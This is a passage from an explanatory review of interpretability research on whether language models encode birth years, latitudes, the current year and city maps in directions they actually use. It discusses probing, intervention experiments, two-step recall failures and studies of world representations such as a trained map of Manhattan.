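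For each intervention, they took two people, such as one born in the 1920s and one in the 1980s. They ran the model on the first person's prompt but replaced the activation's coordinate along the chosen direction with the second person's. If the model uses that direction for birth year, its prediction should move from the 1920s to the 1980s. The intervention loss is the average squared difference, in decades, between the new prediction and the second person's true decade.

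As a reference, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a direction by training on the results of interventions instead of on decoding accuracy. They also fitted ridge probes with a range of penalties and kept the probe with the lowest intervention loss.

| Direction | Decoding loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
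| Ordinary least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge, penalty 10,000 | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

The least-squares probe decoded best, but intervening along its direction gave a loss of 13.7, the same as no intervention. Its angle to the DAS direction is close to what chance would give, since two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are nearly always within about three degrees of a right angle. The ridge probe came within 26.3 degrees of the DAS direction, even though the researchers used interventions only to choose its penalty. The ridge direction also puts little weight on the top principal component, which has a variance of 25,570, so the probe's match with the DAS direction isn't simply a result of picking out the largest variation.

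Emneby and colleagues scaled the birth years to have a variance of 1, so a decoding loss of 0.69 corresponds to an R² of only 0.31. The direction that changed the answer most effectively would therefore look unimpressive if judged by decoding accuracy.

These losses were measured on the data used to fit the probes. On people left out of the fitting, the least-squares probe's loss rose to 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ridge, so an ordinary check on new data would have revealed a problem. The same check would have missed the problem in the paper's other experiment, on a small transformer trained to predict sequences from a simple random process. There the least-squares probe decoded new sequences about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe, but interventions along the least-squares probe's directions still had almost no effect.

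Two people typically differ by about 0.2 along the least-squares direction, compared with 2.8 along the ridge direction, so swaps along the least-squares direction might have failed to change the answer only because they were small. But these are the differences that occur when the model processes real names, so if they have no effect, the model doesn't normally rely on that direction. Emneby and colleagues also ran DAS within the space spanned by the 100 components with the most weight in the least-squares probe, and found no direction there that changed the answer. Those components hold about 35 per cent of the probe's squared weight, so the search didn't cover the whole probe.

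Even the better directions gave only partial control. An intervention loss of 7.1 means a typical miss of about 27 years, compared with 37 with no intervention. If every swap moved the prediction by the same fraction of the distance to the second person's decade, that fraction would be about 28 per cent for ridge and 32 per cent for DAS. It would be larger if the model was unsure of some people's decades before the swap. The results cover only one language model and one quantity. Emneby and colleagues also stress that they have proved only that ridge regression avoids one known way of missing the directions a model uses, not that it finds them.

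### Directions that do change the answer

Gurnee and Tegmark used ridge regression, which gives their probes some protection against this failure. But they chose the penalty by decoding accuracy and did not test whether moving an activation along the probe's direction changes the model's answers. They did intervene on a single neuron in Llama-2-7b whose activity tracks release dates. Fixing that activity at different values changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book.

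Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, had already run a broader test. They used partial least squares, which looks for directions that covary strongly with the target and so tends to avoid low-variance ones. They fitted it to the model's own answers rather than the true values, which weakens the objection that the probe gets its geometry from the researcher. In Llama-2-13b, seven such directions predicted the birth year in the model's answer with an R² of 0.91.

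They then moved activations along one direction at a time. The model at first correctly answered that the philosopher Karl Popper was born in 1902. As they pushed further along one of the birth-year directions, the answer changed to 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968 and finally 2012. Pushing the other way gave 1882 and 1880. Across 100 people not used for fitting, the rank correlation between the size of the push and the stated year was 0.84.

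How well a property could be decoded was a poor guide to how well an intervention could change it. Elevation had the lowest decoding R² of the six properties probed, at 0.43, yet its rank correlation under intervention was 0.88. Longitude had an R² of at least 0.79 but a rank correlation of only 0.55.

The interventions also had large side effects. Pushing activations along a birth-year direction changed the year of death that the model stated, which is reasonable because people born later tend to die later, but it also changed many less closely related quantities. In Llama-2-13b, the average rank correlation was 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for the others. In Llama-2-7b, the model that Emneby and colleagues used, the figures were 0.65 and 0.53. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that the smaller model may encode many properties partly on a shared scale from small to large. If so, what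 looks like a birth-year direction is partly a direction for larger numbers in general.

In *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, Modell (2026) fitted a curve instead of a straight line to Llama-2-7b's encoding of time. Moving activations along this curve changed the years the model gave for famous songs, films and books.

The argument therefore counts against some probes but not against the representation itself, at least for dates. A probe trained without a penalty can decode a birth year along a direction the model does not use, but a suitably penalised probe on the same activations finds a direction along which changing the activations changes the answer. The evidence for coordinates is weaker, consisting mainly of a modest effect for longitude and neurons that help predict climates and continents. All of these interventions changed a single fact about one person, place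 or work, such as a year of birth. Heinzerling and Inui left open whether a model also uses these directions to decide which of two people was born first, though researchers have since changed answers to comparison questions by intervention.

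## The view that the model uses the quantity but fails at the calculation

Shifting a model's activations along the right direction changes the birth year it states, so at least some of what a probe recovers affects the model's output. If the model also uses its encoded dates and positions to compare two people or two places, its mistakes must arise later, when it combines the two values into one answer.

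### Changing a year in the middle of a comparison

El-Shangiti and colleagues tested whether a model uses an encoded year to decide who was born first. Their 5,000 yes/no questions covered only people and places whose years or latitudes Llama-3-8B could state. One question was whether Cristiano Ronaldo was born before Lionel Messi. Their probes used five directions found by partial least squares and had an R² above 0.8.

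For the intervention, they took the first of these directions, v, and added a multiple of it to the activation h at the last token of the second name, leaving the first name alone:

h ← h + α · v / ‖v‖

α sets the size and sign of the push. Ronaldo was born in 1985 and Messi in 1987. If a push moves Messi's encoded year back to 1980, a model that compares the two years should switch its answer from yes to no. The researchers ran this test at each layer, counted how many answers changed, and repeated it with a random direction.

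| Quantity | Value recalled correctly | Comparison answered correctly | Answers changed by the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of birth | 72.3% | 75.6% | clearly more than with a random direction |
| Year of death | 67.0% | 74.8% | clearly more than with a random direction |
| Latitude | 72.0% | 56.0% | little more than with a random direction |

(The percentages are for the best of the ten wordings.) Pushes along a birth-year direction also changed answers in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B.

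The pushes worked only in the earlier layers. In Llama-3-8B they had an effect in roughly the first half of the 32 layers. In Mistral the effect peaked around layer 11 and was gone by about layer 16. Changing the name's activations after that point no longer matters, probably because the relevant information has already passed to later tokens.

### What a changed answer proves

These results are good evidence that the models use something related to birth years when they compare people. But El-Shangiti and colleagues left out the comparisons the model had got wrong when they fitted the probes, which may have favoured pairs for which it compares years over pairs for which it does something else. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the model gets comparisons right than of how it gets a quarter of them wrong.

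The other weakness is that the researchers counted any changed answer. Moving Messi's birth year later should turn some "no" answers into "yes" and never the reverse, but the count includes both. Shifting the activations might also change an answer just by disrupting the model. The random direction only partly controls for this, because it has almost no overlap with anything the model uses, while a direction chosen for its strong link with birth years may overlap with many other things the model uses. For example, the birth-year directions that Heinzerling and Inui found also shift the model's answers about the year of death (with a rank correlation of 0.68 in Llama-2-13B). A stricter test would move the second person's birth year a little at a time and check that the answer changes when that year passes the first person's.

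*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) comes closer to that standard, for lengths given in the prompt. To compare 3 km with 500 m, one can add the difference between the logarithms of the numbers to the difference between the logarithms of the units. The researchers used distributed alignment search to find where Qwen3-4B-Base encodes each difference, then replaced both with values from other questions and counted how often the model gave the answer that the new values required. The replacements did steer the model's decisions. A model that gives one difference too much weight will sometimes fail at the calculation, despite using both inputs, when the differences have opposite signs (3 is less than 500, but a kilometre is more than a metre).

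### Steering a single fact

Interventions on single facts show that a model uses a quantity, but also that the control is coarse. When Heinzerling and Inui pushed Karl Popper's activation steadily backwards along another of their birth-year directions, Llama-2-13B's answers went from 1902 to 1887, 1882, 1883, 1619, 1888 and 1815. For the German town of Zittau, pushes towards a larger population changed the answer from 40,000 to 10 million, then to 1.3 billion and 7.5 billion, roughly the populations of China and the Earth. A rank correlation measures whether answers rise with the push, but not whether they rise by the right amount, and the amount matters when a model has to order two people born five years apart.

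Some of this coarseness probably comes from the method. Heinzerling and Inui pushed activations along one direction at a time, although most of the information about each property was spread over two to six directions. A working direction for birth years is well enough established that Emneby and colleagues chose that property to test which probes find it.

Gurnee and Tegmark found the time neuron, in layer 19 of Llama-2-7b, by looking for neurons whose weights resembled the probe's direction. Its activity had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. In three prompts ending in "was written in 19", holding the neuron at a fixed value on every token changed the probabilities of the next digit enough to shift the predicted decade. Gurnee and Tegmark ran the same test on nine other neurons from that layer for comparison. When they switched the time neuron off and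 ran the model on Wikipedia text, two of the ten predictions that worsened most were digits of a year, and most of the others were words in song and album titles. The neuron therefore affects the dates the model predicts, but three examples can't show how reliably, and none of them required comparing two dates.

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) studied positions described in the prompt, such as "The cup is above the table." They used 61 objects and six relations, and linear probes on Llama-3.2-3B identified the relation almost perfectly. In a three-dimensional space derived from the probes, the vector for "above and right" was close to the sum of the vectors for "above" and "right". Across four such diagonal relations, the angle between the vector and the sum averaged 6 degrees, compared with 67 degrees in the full activation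 space.

They then added the vector for one relation to the activation at the last token, just before the model answered, and asked where the object was. In 100 trials per relation, the model named the intended direction every time for above, below and left, 79 times for right, 62 for in front and 5 for behind, an overall success rate of 74.3 per cent. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because adding a vector right before the answer may simply make the word "above" more likely, without moving any object in an internal scene. The uneven results fit that reading. Tehenan and colleagues suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it spans several tokens, and the number of tokens would matter for producing a phrase but not for representing a position.

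### What one pass through the layers has to do

A model that answers at once has a single pass through its layers in which to do everything. Each layer has two parts. Attention lets a token take in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each token's activation separately. To say which of two people died first, or how far apart two cities are, the model has to do the following:

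1. Recall the date or position of each name, usually at the name's last token.
2. Bring both values to the same token by attention. This is normally the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer.
3. Combine them there, by a subtraction for order or something close to the haversine formula for distance.
4. Turn the result into a word or number before the layers run out.

The model can recall the two values in parallel, since they belong to different tokens, but it can't combine them until both are available. Adding days to a date may take more steps for longer intervals, but the model has a fixed number of layers.

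Mental arithmetic shows how quickly a model can do the later steps. *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of the network Llama-3-8B needed for sums of three numbers between 0 and 100, which it got right 99.4 per cent of the time without written steps. In the early layers, the researchers replaced each token's activation with its average over many other sums containing the same token in the same place. This kept the token's own number and the general form of the problem, but removed anything the token had picked up about the other numbers.

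The model's accuracy barely fell when they did this for the first 15 layers, but collapsed when they did it for 16. After that, only the last token had to attend to the others, and only in layers 15 and 16 (counting from zero). This stripped-down version still solved 99.5 per cent of the sums that the full model could solve. The researchers also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer to see which word it favours. The correct answer appeared at the last token from around layer 24. So the model gathered the numbers in two layers and took about eight more to add them, with several layers remaining.

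The timing agrees with El-Shangiti and colleagues' results. In Llama-3-8B, changing the second name's activation stops having an effect about halfway through the layers, which is also where information about the numbers in a sum moves to the last token. The model may compute a rough answer before an exact one. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), a model with more than 40 layers had approximated the size of a difference fairly well by layers 23 to 26, but a number became its most likely next token only from layer 36.

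Solving a problem in ordinary language seems to take more computation than solving a bare sum. When the same two numbers appeared in a story about John's and Jane's cookies, the full Llama-3-8B was still right 99.8 per cent of the time, but the stripped-down version solved almost none of the problems. The story gave the model the numbers, whereas a question about Portland and Toronto is also in ordinary language but requires the model to recall the cities' coordinates.

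A model can fail at arithmetic even when it has enough layers for the calculation. Llama-3-8B solved only 30 per cent of problems of the form A − B + C, while Llama-3.1-8B, which has the same number of layers but was trained differently, solved 98 per cent.

### Where two-step recall breaks down

Running out of layers is a more serious problem when one recall depends on another. To complete "Mozart's father's birthplace is", a model must first identify Leopold Mozart and then recall that he was born in Augsburg. *Back Attention* (2025) traced such questions through a 32-layer model. The model recalled general features of a person or thing in about layers 7 to 20, and specific relations such as a birthplace in layers 20 to 31. When it answered wrongly, the features of the intermediate person did not reach the place where they were needed until layer 28. That left four layers for the second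 recall, and the model tended to give the intermediate person as its answer. It is fairly clear that the second recall fails because the first result arrives after most of the layers that could use it.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar split between layers in a model trained on two-step questions. The model identified the intermediate item in the layers up to layer 5, and the probability of the final answer began to rise after that.

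Other models don't follow this sequence. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) took questions that GPT-J and Llama 3 answered correctly and recorded the first layer at which each item in the chain could be read from the last token. On three-step questions, Llama 3's final answer appeared on average around layer 5, while the two intermediate items appeared around layers 15 and 18. If the model were working through the chain in order, the intermediate items would come first. Either it reached the answer another way or the method missed earlier traces of those items, so the delay that *Back Attention* describes can't be the full explanation.

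Models can also fail at two-step reasoning when the prompt supplies every fact. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models seven short sentences: three people's birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and a question about one of the birth years. The largest models had 8 billion parameters and had trained on a trillion tokens, half as many as Llama-2. None of them reliably beat the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing, and changing the wording or the answer format didn't help. The models had no facts to remember and no long text to search, so the failure was in following the link from one person to the other.

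How a model learned two facts also affects whether it can combine them. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, which neither could have seen before. The models failed to combine two invented facts in a direct answer, but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real. A single pass can therefore be enough for two steps, but not for every pair of facts the model knows.

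Larger and newer models do better, but still make many mistakes. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, from January 2026, includes questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Without chain-of-thought (CoT) reasoning, meaning without writing out intermediate steps, Gemini 3 Pro got 60 per cent of the two-step questions and 34 per cent of the three-step ones right. Claude Opus 4 got 31 and 7 per cent.

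Models have improved more slowly at working without written reasoning than they have in general. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) found that GPT-5.5, without writing anything down, can do tasks that take a person about three minutes half the time. This figure has taken about twice as long to double as the equivalent one for software tasks with written reasoning, and Redwood Research attributes most gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. A person who knows when Dante and Sagan died can put the deaths in order in seconds, but would probably need more than three minutes to work through the haversine formula by hand. Models that answer directly do find exact distances much harder than order, as this measure would suggest.

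Models have trouble giving people's birth years in the Japanese calendar, a task that closely resembles two-step recall because the model must recall the year before it can convert it. A late first step is less likely to cause errors in simple comparisons, such as deciding who was born first, because the model doesn't need one person's birth year to recall the other's.

### Having both values without comparing them

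For simple comparisons, the model may not carry out the calculation at all. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters to compare quantities such as the lengths of rivers, the elevations of mountains and the populations of cities, and also to give the values themselves. For every model, ordering the pairs by the values it gave produced the right answer substantially more often than asking it to compare them directly. Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B gave more accurate values than some much bigger models but compared them less well, so a lack of knowledge can't explain their worse comparisons.

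Lehmann and colleagues then selected questions in which the accuracy of the stated values, the order of the names and the fame of the things compared varied independently. For most of the small and medium-sized models, the order of the two names affected accuracy more than whether the model knew the values. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the larger item was in the position the model tended to choose. Models of 32 billion parameters relied more on their stated values, especially when the two values were far apart or accurate. The smallest models showed almost no such pattern.

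Models seem to learn the comparison late in training, if at all. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked the OLMo-2 models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger, and checked what best predicted their answers at each stage of training. Early on, the best predictor was how often each country had appeared in the training text, and later it was the country's position in the question. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never learned to choose by actual area, while the 13-billion-parameter model did so after about a trillion tokens and the 32-billion one after about 400 billion.

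Chan and colleagues also trained much smaller models, with 163 million parameters and 12 layers, on ordinary text mixed with sentences stating the result of a comparison. The models learned to choose by area when these sentences made up 0.1 per cent of the text, but not when they made up 0.01 per cent. The test questions used the same countries as the training sentences, so the models may have memorized some answers. Still, 12 layers were enough, which suggests that the 7-billion-parameter model did not fail for lack of depth. Ordinary text contains few direct comparisons, and a bigger model needs fewer of them to learn.

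In other cases, information about both values reaches the end of the question and the answer is still wrong. Yuchi and colleagues fitted probes there that nearly always identified the larger of two numbers, although the models often answered wrongly. Even GPT-4.1 makes many mistakes when one of the numbers is in scientific notation. However, a linear probe can do the subtraction itself, so its success shows that information about both numbers had reached the same token, but not that the model had compared them. The model could be failing to compare the numbers or to put the result into words.

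El-Shangiti and colleagues ran a similar probe on the last token of their questions. It predicted "yes" or "no" almost perfectly for births and deaths and less well for latitudes. If they again left out the questions the model got wrong, the probe may only have detected the answer the model was about to give.

### Years, latitudes and national borders

Models most plausibly fail at the calculation when they have to add a long interval to a date. The question supplies the starting date, so the model doesn't have to recall anything, and Zhang and colleagues made models fail far more often just by stating the interval in days. This explanation is also reasonable for the order of births and deaths, because the model can recall the years and changing an encoded year changes the answer, yet a quarter of the answers are still wrong.

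The results for latitude don't fit this view. Deciding whether Cairo is further north than Jerusalem takes the same subtraction as deciding whether Ronaldo was born before Messi, and Llama-3-8B recalled latitudes as often as birth years. If the calculation were the weak step, the model should do about equally well on both, but it scored 20 points lower on latitude. However, models may learn to compare each property separately, and texts may mention who came first more often than which town is further north. Chan and colleagues did find that even the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 learned some comparisons and struggled with others.

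That reply doesn't explain the intervention results. A faulty calculation still depends on its inputs, so shifting a place's encoded latitude should change many answers, even if the new answers are often wrong. In Llama-3-8B, it changed barely more answers than a random shift did. Either the probe found a direction the model doesn't use, or latitude plays little part in the answer.

A failed subtraction also does not explain why errors about direction are systematic. Like noise, it should cause the most errors when two cities are at similar latitudes, whichever countries they are in, but the actual errors follow national borders.

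## The view that models answer from separate associations, with no shared map or timeline

A model may give Reno's coordinates correctly and still put Reno northeast of San Diego. On this view, it gets the direction from a separately learned association, that Nevada lies east of California, without using the coordinates. A quantity that a probe recovers can then affect one kind of answer but not another, because nothing in training forced both to use it.

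This view would explain several results that noise and faulty calculation don't. It would explain why errors about direction follow national borders (the hierarchical bias described earlier), since the model would be answering from facts about countries. It would also explain why GPT-4 could print the right coordinates for Portland and Toronto and still get the direction wrong, and why shifting a place's encoded latitude rarely changed Llama-3-8B's answer about which place is further north. But the same kind of shift did change answers about who was born first, so the view can't hold equally for every quantity. To test it properly, a researcher would take two kinds of question that seem to depend on the same quantity, change the model's answer to one, and check whether its answer to the other changes accordingly.

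### Two answers about the current year

The year that a model treats as the present suits such a test because it can be measured in two ways. One is to ask the model what year it is. The other is to have it continue "In 1960 there", where "was" places 1960 in the past and "will" would place it in the future. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*

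For each year in a range, the tense task compares the model's total probability for "was" and "were" with its total for "is", "are" and "will". The first year in which the second total is higher is the current year implied by the model's use of tense. Across 13 models without instruction training, the implied year differed from the end date of the training text by an average of 0.85 years.

The direct task's result was the average of the years a model gave in reply to ten prompts, such as "Today, the year is". Before instruction training, OLMo2-1B's replies averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the prompts. Afterwards, every prompt produced 2023, the year the model's training text ended. Both tasks then gave nearly the same year, so someone who looked only at the answers would conclude that the model has a single current date.

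The researchers used distributed alignment search on OLMo2-7B to find what the tense depends on. They replaced the activation's coordinate along a single direction with the one from a prompt containing a different year, and checked whether the tense changed to match. At the last token of the year, they found a direction that worked in layers 4 to 22. A random direction gave the right tense in only 14 per cent of cases, the share in which the tense didn't need to change. In the early layers, the direction also worked when the new coordinate came from a number in a sum, such as the 1789 in "732 - 1 + 1789 is", so there it seems to encode something about four-digit numbers in general.

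The researchers tested the direct question by switching off parts of the network, five layers at a time at one token, and measuring the effect on the year the model gave. The tokens and layers that mattered varied with the wording, and "What is the current year?" and "Current year:" did not share a consistent pattern. Often the first token of the prompt had the most influence, even when it had nothing to do with time.

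This contrast is weaker evidence than it looks. The tense prompt contains a year, so the year's token is an obvious place to look for a date. The direct question contains no year, so its answer would have to come from somewhere else even if both tasks used the same stored date. Attempts to change the date are more informative.

### Changing one year without the other

Van Adrichem and colleagues gave OLMo2-1B instruction training with a system prompt, a text placed before the conversation, that included the current year. They then tested the model with each of the 351 years from 1900 to 2250 in that prompt. It gave the prompt's year as the current year in 94.6 per cent of cases, but its use of tense implied that year in only 1.7 per cent. The year implied by its tense was always between 2019 and 2030. With 1988 in the prompt, for example, the model answered that the year was 1988 but still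 favoured the past tense for every year up to 2021.

They also tried changing the weights. In one method, they added a constant to every four-digit number in the instruction-training data. In two others, they edited a few layers directly, targeting the stated year in one and the link between years and tenses in the other. The table shows results for two of their eight target years.

| Change to OLMo2-1B | Target 1988: stated year | Target 1988: year implied by tense | Target 2041: stated year | Target 2041: year implied by tense |
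|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 1988 | 2022 | 2041 | 2024 |
| Training on shifted years | 1988 | 2020 | 2041 | 2040 |
| Edit aimed at the stated year | 1988 | 2023 | 2041 | 2020 |
| Edit aimed at tense | 2023 | 1988 | 2023 | 2041 |

If a single stored date drove both answers, an edit that moved one should have moved the other. Across the eight targets, the edits aimed at tense brought the tense-implied year to within six years of the target but left the stated year at 2022 or 2023. The edits aimed at the stated year moved it to the target every time but left the tense-implied year between 2020 and 2023. But an edit can add a new response without changing a stored date, so these results don't rule out a common source in the unedited model. Training on shifted years, by contrast, moved both answers close to the target when the target was not too far from the present.

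Other models show the split less consistently. When the system prompt gave a new year, Qwen3.5-9B and the larger Qwen3.5-27B always stated that year when asked directly. The year implied by their choice of tense matched it only 1.1 per cent of the time for the 9B model, and 53.3 per cent for the 27B model. Gemma-3-4B did better on tense (39.9 per cent) than on the direct question (23.1 per cent). These scores count only exact matches, so an implied year that shifted most of the way to the target would still count as a failure.

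One might also object that a system prompt doesn't settle the right tense, because it gives the date of a conversation, whereas the words "In 1995 there" could come from a text of any date. The model may be continuing the phrase as its training text usually does. That explanation is very close to what the view claims, and there is direct evidence for it. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted how often each tense followed "In [year] there" in samples of OLMo2's training text. These counts implied a current year of 2020 for the first stage of training and 2024 for the second. The tenses that OLMo2-7B produced implied 2022 and 2024 for the same stages.

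A year written in the prompt controls the tense, but this link also seems not to extend to events whose year the model would have to recall. The researchers gave OLMo2 models 29 prompts such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", for events dated from 2010 to 2028. The models mostly used the past tense throughout this range, even for events after the end of the training text. This could be another failure of two-step recall, since the model would have to date the event before choosing a tense. Small models may also store little information about future events.

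In a further test, models had to name the most recent holder of a title or host of an event, for 18 facts that change over time. OLMo2 models without instruction training gave an answer that was current at the end of their training text only 4 per cent of the time, and 81 per cent of their answers were once correct but out of date. Each outdated answer implies a period. Naming PyeongChang as the most recent winter Olympics host, for example, implies that the year is between 2018 and 2021. The implied years varied widely from fact to fact, and no model's answers converged on a single year.

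Differences like these can arise even within a single task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared 32 variants of four tasks, including arithmetic and completing sequences, in three models. For each variant, the researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that accounts for the model's answers. A circuit found on one variant often failed to account for those on another. A model might therefore use its encoded coordinates to answer a question about direction but not use them when the question is reworded.

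### Why training need not merge two versions of the same thing

Howe and Wingate (2026), in *Language models struggle with compartmentalization*, tested whether ordinary training prevents a model from learning the same thing twice. They made several copies of a model's vocabulary and wrote each training text in one of them, using the copies equally often. The copies shared no tokens, but the order in which corresponding tokens followed one another was exactly the same in each. An efficient model would learn the patterns of English once and apply them to every copy.

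The models, which had between 1.1 million and about a billion parameters, mostly did not learn a solution shared across the copies. With eight copies, a model of 42 million parameters needed five times as many training steps as the same model with one copy to reach a given accuracy. The slowdown vanished when each word started with the same vector in every copy, even though training was free to move the vectors apart. A shared solution was therefore available, but ordinary training from random starting vectors did not find it.

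Showing the models how the copies correspond usually didn't help either. Howe and Wingate added texts that appeared first in one copy and then in another. The models soon learned to translate between the copies almost perfectly, but for most numbers of copies they kept learning each one separately. For a billion-parameter model with eight copies, the translations began to help only when they made up half of the data. A model's ability to convert one form into another is therefore not evidence that it stores the content once.

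The set-up exaggerates the problem for geography, because questions about distance and direction use the same city names. But the researchers also trained models on the same people's details written both as biographies and as questions with answers. These models did worse than models trained with a separate vocabulary for each format, so the formats were competing for the network's capacity instead of supporting each other. Most of a language model's training text about places is closer to a biography than to a question.

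Other training data can lead a network to reuse one representation across contexts. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) trained a small transformer on the same three functions written in several programming languages. Interventions computed from other contexts changed the function as effectively as those computed from the same context, which suggests that the network encoded each function once for all the languages. Whether a network learns one representation for two uses of the same information seems to depend on the training data, and Park's experiments with cities vary that data systematically.

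### Seven tasks on one set of cities

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers, with six layers, on questions about 5,075 real cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. Each city had a random number in place of a name, so the name gave no clue to the position, and the models never saw coordinates. Park laid the cities out on a flat map and generated a million examples of each of seven tasks:

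- the distance between two cities
- the compass direction from one city to another, in eight sectors
- the angle formed by three cities
- the area of the triangle between three cities
- the length of the boundary around several cities
- whether a city lies inside the area enclosed by others
- whether the line between two cities crosses the line between two others

Park first trained a separate model on each task. The crossing task was too hard to learn alone. In each of the other six models, a linear probe could recover the cities' coordinates, with an R² that came close to 1. Yet the models arranged the cities in very different ways. In the main directions of variation, the distance model put them on thread-like curves, the angle model on a sheet, and the compass model in separate clusters. A high probe score was therefore compatible with several different internal layouts. (Park fitted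 the probes without a penalty, so the directions they found may not be ones that the models use.)

To compare the layouts, Park used centred kernel alignment (CKA). For each pair of cities i and j, one computes how similar their activations are in the first model, Kᵢⱼ, and in the second, Lᵢⱼ, after centring both tables of similarities. Then

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √( Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ² )

where the sums run over all pairs. A score of 1 means that the two models arrange the cities in the same way, up to rotation and scale. Between models trained on different single tasks, the score could be as low as 0.48, and the distance model differed most from the rest.

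Training on two tasks at once made the models' layouts more similar. Every pair of two-task models scored at least 0.84, including pairs with no task in common. Models could also learn the crossing task when trained on any other task alongside it, perhaps because they learned the positions from the other task. A model trained on all seven tasks learned them all, and its two main directions of variation showed a recognisable map of the world without any probe.

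This is good evidence against the strongest form of the view, that networks always learn each kind of answer separately. A network trained on enough different questions about the same places can learn one map. But Park did not intervene on that map to check whether all seven tasks depend on it, and a further experiment found that the tasks don't share everything.

### Cities that work for only one task

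Park then invented 100 cities in the middle of the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and trained the seven-task model further on questions about them. Each run included 100,000 examples of a single task with the new cities, plus old examples to keep the model from forgetting the other cities. If all seven tasks used one map, the model should have been able to use a city learned through any one task in the other six.

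The tasks measure error in different units, so Park converted each result to a common scale. If e₀ is the model's error on Atlantis before the extra training, e its error afterwards and e_s its error on ordinary cities, the improvement is

log(e₀ / e) / log(e₀ / e_s)

which is 0 if nothing has changed and 1 if the new cities are as good as the old ones. If the error starts at 1,000 and falls to 100, and ordinary cities have an error of 10, the improvement is 0.5.

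A model that learned the new cities through angles could use them to a large extent in every other task, but one that learned them through distances could use them only for distances. The second model could accurately give the distance to a city in Atlantis without being able to give its direction.

Park next trained the model on the new cities through two tasks at a time, in all 21 combinations. Most combinations did roughly at least as well on any task as the better of the two corresponding one-task runs, as one would expect, but those that included distance often did worse. The distance examples therefore interfered with what the model would have learned from the other task.

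To find where the model had placed the new cities, Park fitted a linear probe to 4,000 ordinary cities and applied it to those in Atlantis. The probe's errors were nearly ten times as large when the extra training had included distance as when it hadn't. A model that saw Atlantis from the start of training placed its cities as accurately as any others, so their Atlantic position did not cause the errors. A wider model, with about four times the parameters, had the same trouble with distance.

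Park suggests that training on distances changes parts of the activations that the other tasks don't use. A network could then answer old questions from a shared map but represent new facts in parts of the activations that only one kind of task uses. Park doesn't know why distance has this effect, and the results are correlational and come from very small networks and exact, artificial data. If large models behave similarly, a model that learns about a town mainly from texts giving its distance from somewhere else could give that distance accurately but not the direction. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) proposes a related test for other networks, which trains a model further on small invented datasets that all obey a supposed world model and then checks whether it extrapolates in line with that world model.

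### Links between pairs instead of positions

A model can also answer questions about order or kinship without giving anyone a position, by storing how each pair is related and combining the relations when a question requires it. Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026), in *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, tested whether models assign positions or combine stored relations when a prompt states two relations among three people or things. They used 11 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters and 14 kinds of relation, including family ties and who is older than whom.

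Their test for family ties used two prompts with the same second statement, that Beth has a daughter Carol. In the first prompt, Alice has a daughter Beth, so Carol is Alice's granddaughter. In the second, Alice has a mother Beth, so Carol is Alice's sister. The researchers ran the model on the first prompt but replaced its activations for the shared statement with those from the second prompt.

The model should now treat Carol as Alice's sister if her activation encoded her place in the whole family, but as Alice's granddaughter if it encoded only her link to Beth, which the model would combine with the unchanged link between Alice and Beth. The models mostly treated her as the granddaughter, and results for the other kinds of relation were similar. However, some answers, mainly about family trees, moved towards the second prompt or matched it closely, so the models sometimes encode more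 than the latest link.

Qin and colleagues also made a model contradict itself by editing a small part of what it had stored about Alice. It then answered that Alice's daughter is Beth but that Beth's mother is Daisy, a name from another prompt. A single timeline would make such a contradiction harder to produce, because "A is older than B" and "B is younger than A" follow from the same two positions.

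The prompt supplied all these relations, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a model stores the geography it learned in training. Storing links also does not in itself make answers wrong, since the larger models reliably inferred the unstated relations. Errors arise when the available links are misleading, as with Reno and Nevada.

### The dispute over a map of Manhattan

Two studies of the same network reached opposite conclusions about whether it has a coherent map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route consisted of a starting point, a destination and a list of turns such as north or southwest. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with varying traffic, and a third from random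 walks.

All three models almost always chose a turn that exists, and a linear probe could usually identify the current intersection. The researchers then applied a stricter test, called compression. Two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination can be continued in the same ways, so a model with one map should accept the same continuations after both. The researchers also forced the models off their chosen routes by substituting the legal turn that the model rated least likely.

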